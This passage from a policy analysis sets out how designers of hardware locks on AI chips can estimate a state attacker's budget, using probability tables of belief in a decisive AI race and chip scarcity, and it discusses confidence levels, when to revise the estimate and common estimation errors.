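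The $1 billion in RAND's top grade and in Petrie's design is still a reasonable guess at what a state would spend searching for an attack method. In the earlier example, A funded 13 research teams for $1.3 billion. A specification that assumes a total attacker budget of $1 billion covers only the search, not the price of a stolen signing key or the cost of processing the chips one by one.

### Filling in a table of beliefs and scarcity

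The designer can start by naming an owner, a stock of chips and a date, then make a table with the owner's belief in the rows and the scarcity of other chips in the columns. This table is for A's 100,000 chips. As before, an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 plus $150,000 times A's probability of a decisive race, and A won't pay more than equivalent chips would cost. The middle column uses the October asking price for H200s.

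| Probability A gives to a decisive race | Equivalents at $50,000 | Equivalents at $112,500 | No other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 100% | $5 billion | $11.3 billion | $18 billion |

Scarcity also makes chips worth more for ordinary work. If such a chip is worth $48,700, as in the earlier calculation for a country under export controls, the first two figures in the last column rise to about $4.9 billion and $6.2 billion.

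These figures all assume that the attack works immediately. A designer should reduce them for delay only if the controls themselves cause it. The controls cause a delay if each chip needs weeks of laboratory work, but not if the attacker can buy a stolen key.

### Choosing a figure and stating the confidence

Next, the designer assigns a probability to each row and column, say 35%, 40%, 20% and 5% for the rows and 50%, 30% and 20% for the columns. If belief and scarcity are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that A's budget is at most $5 billion and a 97.5% chance that it is at most $10.5 billion.

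A's average budget of about $4.9 billion is a poor design figure because A would be willing to spend more than that in a quarter of cases. A government can reasonably use an average to decide what its own chips are worth, but a designer who wants to stop most attackers has to look at the upper end of the range.

Belief in a decisive advantage and chip scarcity may also rise together. If Washington tightens export controls because it fears a decisive race, Beijing loses a source of chips and may conclude that the race is real. Suppose other chips are always expensive or unavailable in the cases where A puts the probability at 50% or more. Then $5 billion covers only 75% of cases, and $10.5 billion covers 95%. This designer might reasonably choose $10.5 billion, since covering the remaining 5% would require up to $18 billion.

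The $10.5 billion then has to be converted into an engineering requirement. Spread over 100,000 chips, it comes to $105,000 per chip. If the controls depend on one secret, the requirement applies to the cost of obtaining that secret, and it rises with the number of chips the secret unlocks.

Splitting the secret reduces the problem. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With a separate key for every 10,000 chips, stealing one key is worth about $1.05 billion to A.

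Money is only part of the description. Like RAND's grades, a specification should also give the attacker's staff and time, and it should record whether the attacker needs to hide. For A, the entry might read:

> The controls should deter a state that openly owns 100,000 of these chips, admits no inspectors, has 3,000 specialists and two years, and would spend up to $10.5 billion. As of December 2026, we are 95% confident that its budget is no higher.

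That confidence concerns the budget. The designer also needs an estimate of whether the controls really cost $10.5 billion to break. If the designer is 70% sure of that, and the two estimates are independent, the chance that the controls deter A is at least

0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, or about two in three.

That might satisfy a chipmaker that wants to discourage attacks. It probably wouldn't satisfy a government that planned to relax its export controls because the chips had locks, since O'Gara and colleagues think that might require extremely high confidence. Even Nevo and colleagues write only that their highest level of protection "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, whereas the lower levels "can likely" stop the attackers they are meant for.

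Some budgets will exceed the cost of breaking any feasible design. The designer can still raise the cost of unlocking each chip, so that the state unlocks fewer of them, and make a break take longer, so that the chips are worth less by the time they work. Making breaks visible also helps, because the supplier can then stop further deliveries.

### When to reopen the figure

A change in export rules, such as a final version of the American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, can move the owner from one column to another. If A thinks a decisive race is 50% likely and loses its last source of $50,000 chips, its budget rises from $5 billion to $10.5 billion. The budget of a state that is certain of a decisive race falls from $18 billion to $5 billion if someone starts selling it chips at that price.

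A narrowing gap between the rivals can raise or lower the value of a chip, depending on how decisive a lead in compute is. In the earlier calculations, drawing level with the rival nearly halved the value of A's next chip when *r* was 1, but multiplied it more than 300-fold when *r* was 4. A designer who sees the gap closing should recalculate the whole table for several values of *r*.

A state AI project is another reason to revisit the attacker budget. In the invented example, an order that took a third of all AI chips for one training run raised the probability that the government believed in a decisive race from 20% to 71%. If A itself put a 71% probability on the race being decisive, the value of its 100,000 chips would rise from $6 billion to about $13.7 billion, well above the attacker budget. Other warning signs include a sudden order for openly restricted chips and reports that somebody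 has unlocked one.

Revising the attacker budget does little for chips that have already shipped. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work began in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034, so the first specification has to allow for several years of change. The designer can leave some settings adjustable. In the flexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues, each chip stops working unless it installs an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. The parties that control the updates could shorten that interval when the risk rises.

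Ansari points out that governments can impose controls on chips only while a few companies make the advanced ones. As China's factories improve, A has less reason to break the security of foreign chips, but their designer also has less influence over what A uses.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to treat a state as a firm, setting the attacker's budget at the number of chips multiplied by their price whether the owner is a cloud company or a defence ministry. This calculation is fine for smugglers and for Ansari's commercial firms, but for A it gives $3 billion, which on the probabilities above is enough in only 35% of cases. If the rental rule closes A's last source of chips and the budget in the specification doesn't change, the designer has estimated what a reseller would spend rather than what a state would.

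Other specifications go to the opposite extreme and treat the state's budget as infinite, which makes specifying a defense seem impossible. The usual sign is a phrase such as "state-level attacker" with no sum, staff or deadline attached. A specification can't guide an engineer if it assumes a state can break any lock and so gives no reason to prefer one that costs $20 billion to break over one that costs $1 billion. In every case in the table above, the $1 billion lock would fail and the $20 billion lock would hold.

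Designers can also mistake their own beliefs for the rival's. An American engineer who thinks there is a 50% chance of a decisive race may enter 50% for Beijing and get a budget of $10.5 billion, while a sceptical colleague enters zero and gets $3 billion. Neither figure is based on evidence about Beijing. Signs of this error are that the sources for the rival's belief all come from the designer's own country, or that the budget changes depending on who writes the specification. Designers can check the number against what the rival has bought, refused or ordered. For instance, Beijing refused most of the H200s on offer, which makes it implausible that it was nearly certain of a decisive race in 2026, whatever Americans thought.

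Finally, designers sometimes base the attacker's budget on what leaders say. After Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, the earlier calculation raised the probability that he believed it from 20% to 25%. If A's leader made the same speech and the designer applied the same change to the probability A assigns to a race, the value of A's chips would rise from $6 billion to $6.75 billion. A designer who took the speech literally would enter $18 billion. A sign of this error is that the attacker's budget jumps after a public statement although the state has not changed its spending, purchases or orders to its agencies. Relying on speeches can also make the budget too low, if a government talks about cooperation while its intelligence service is hiring chip engineers.
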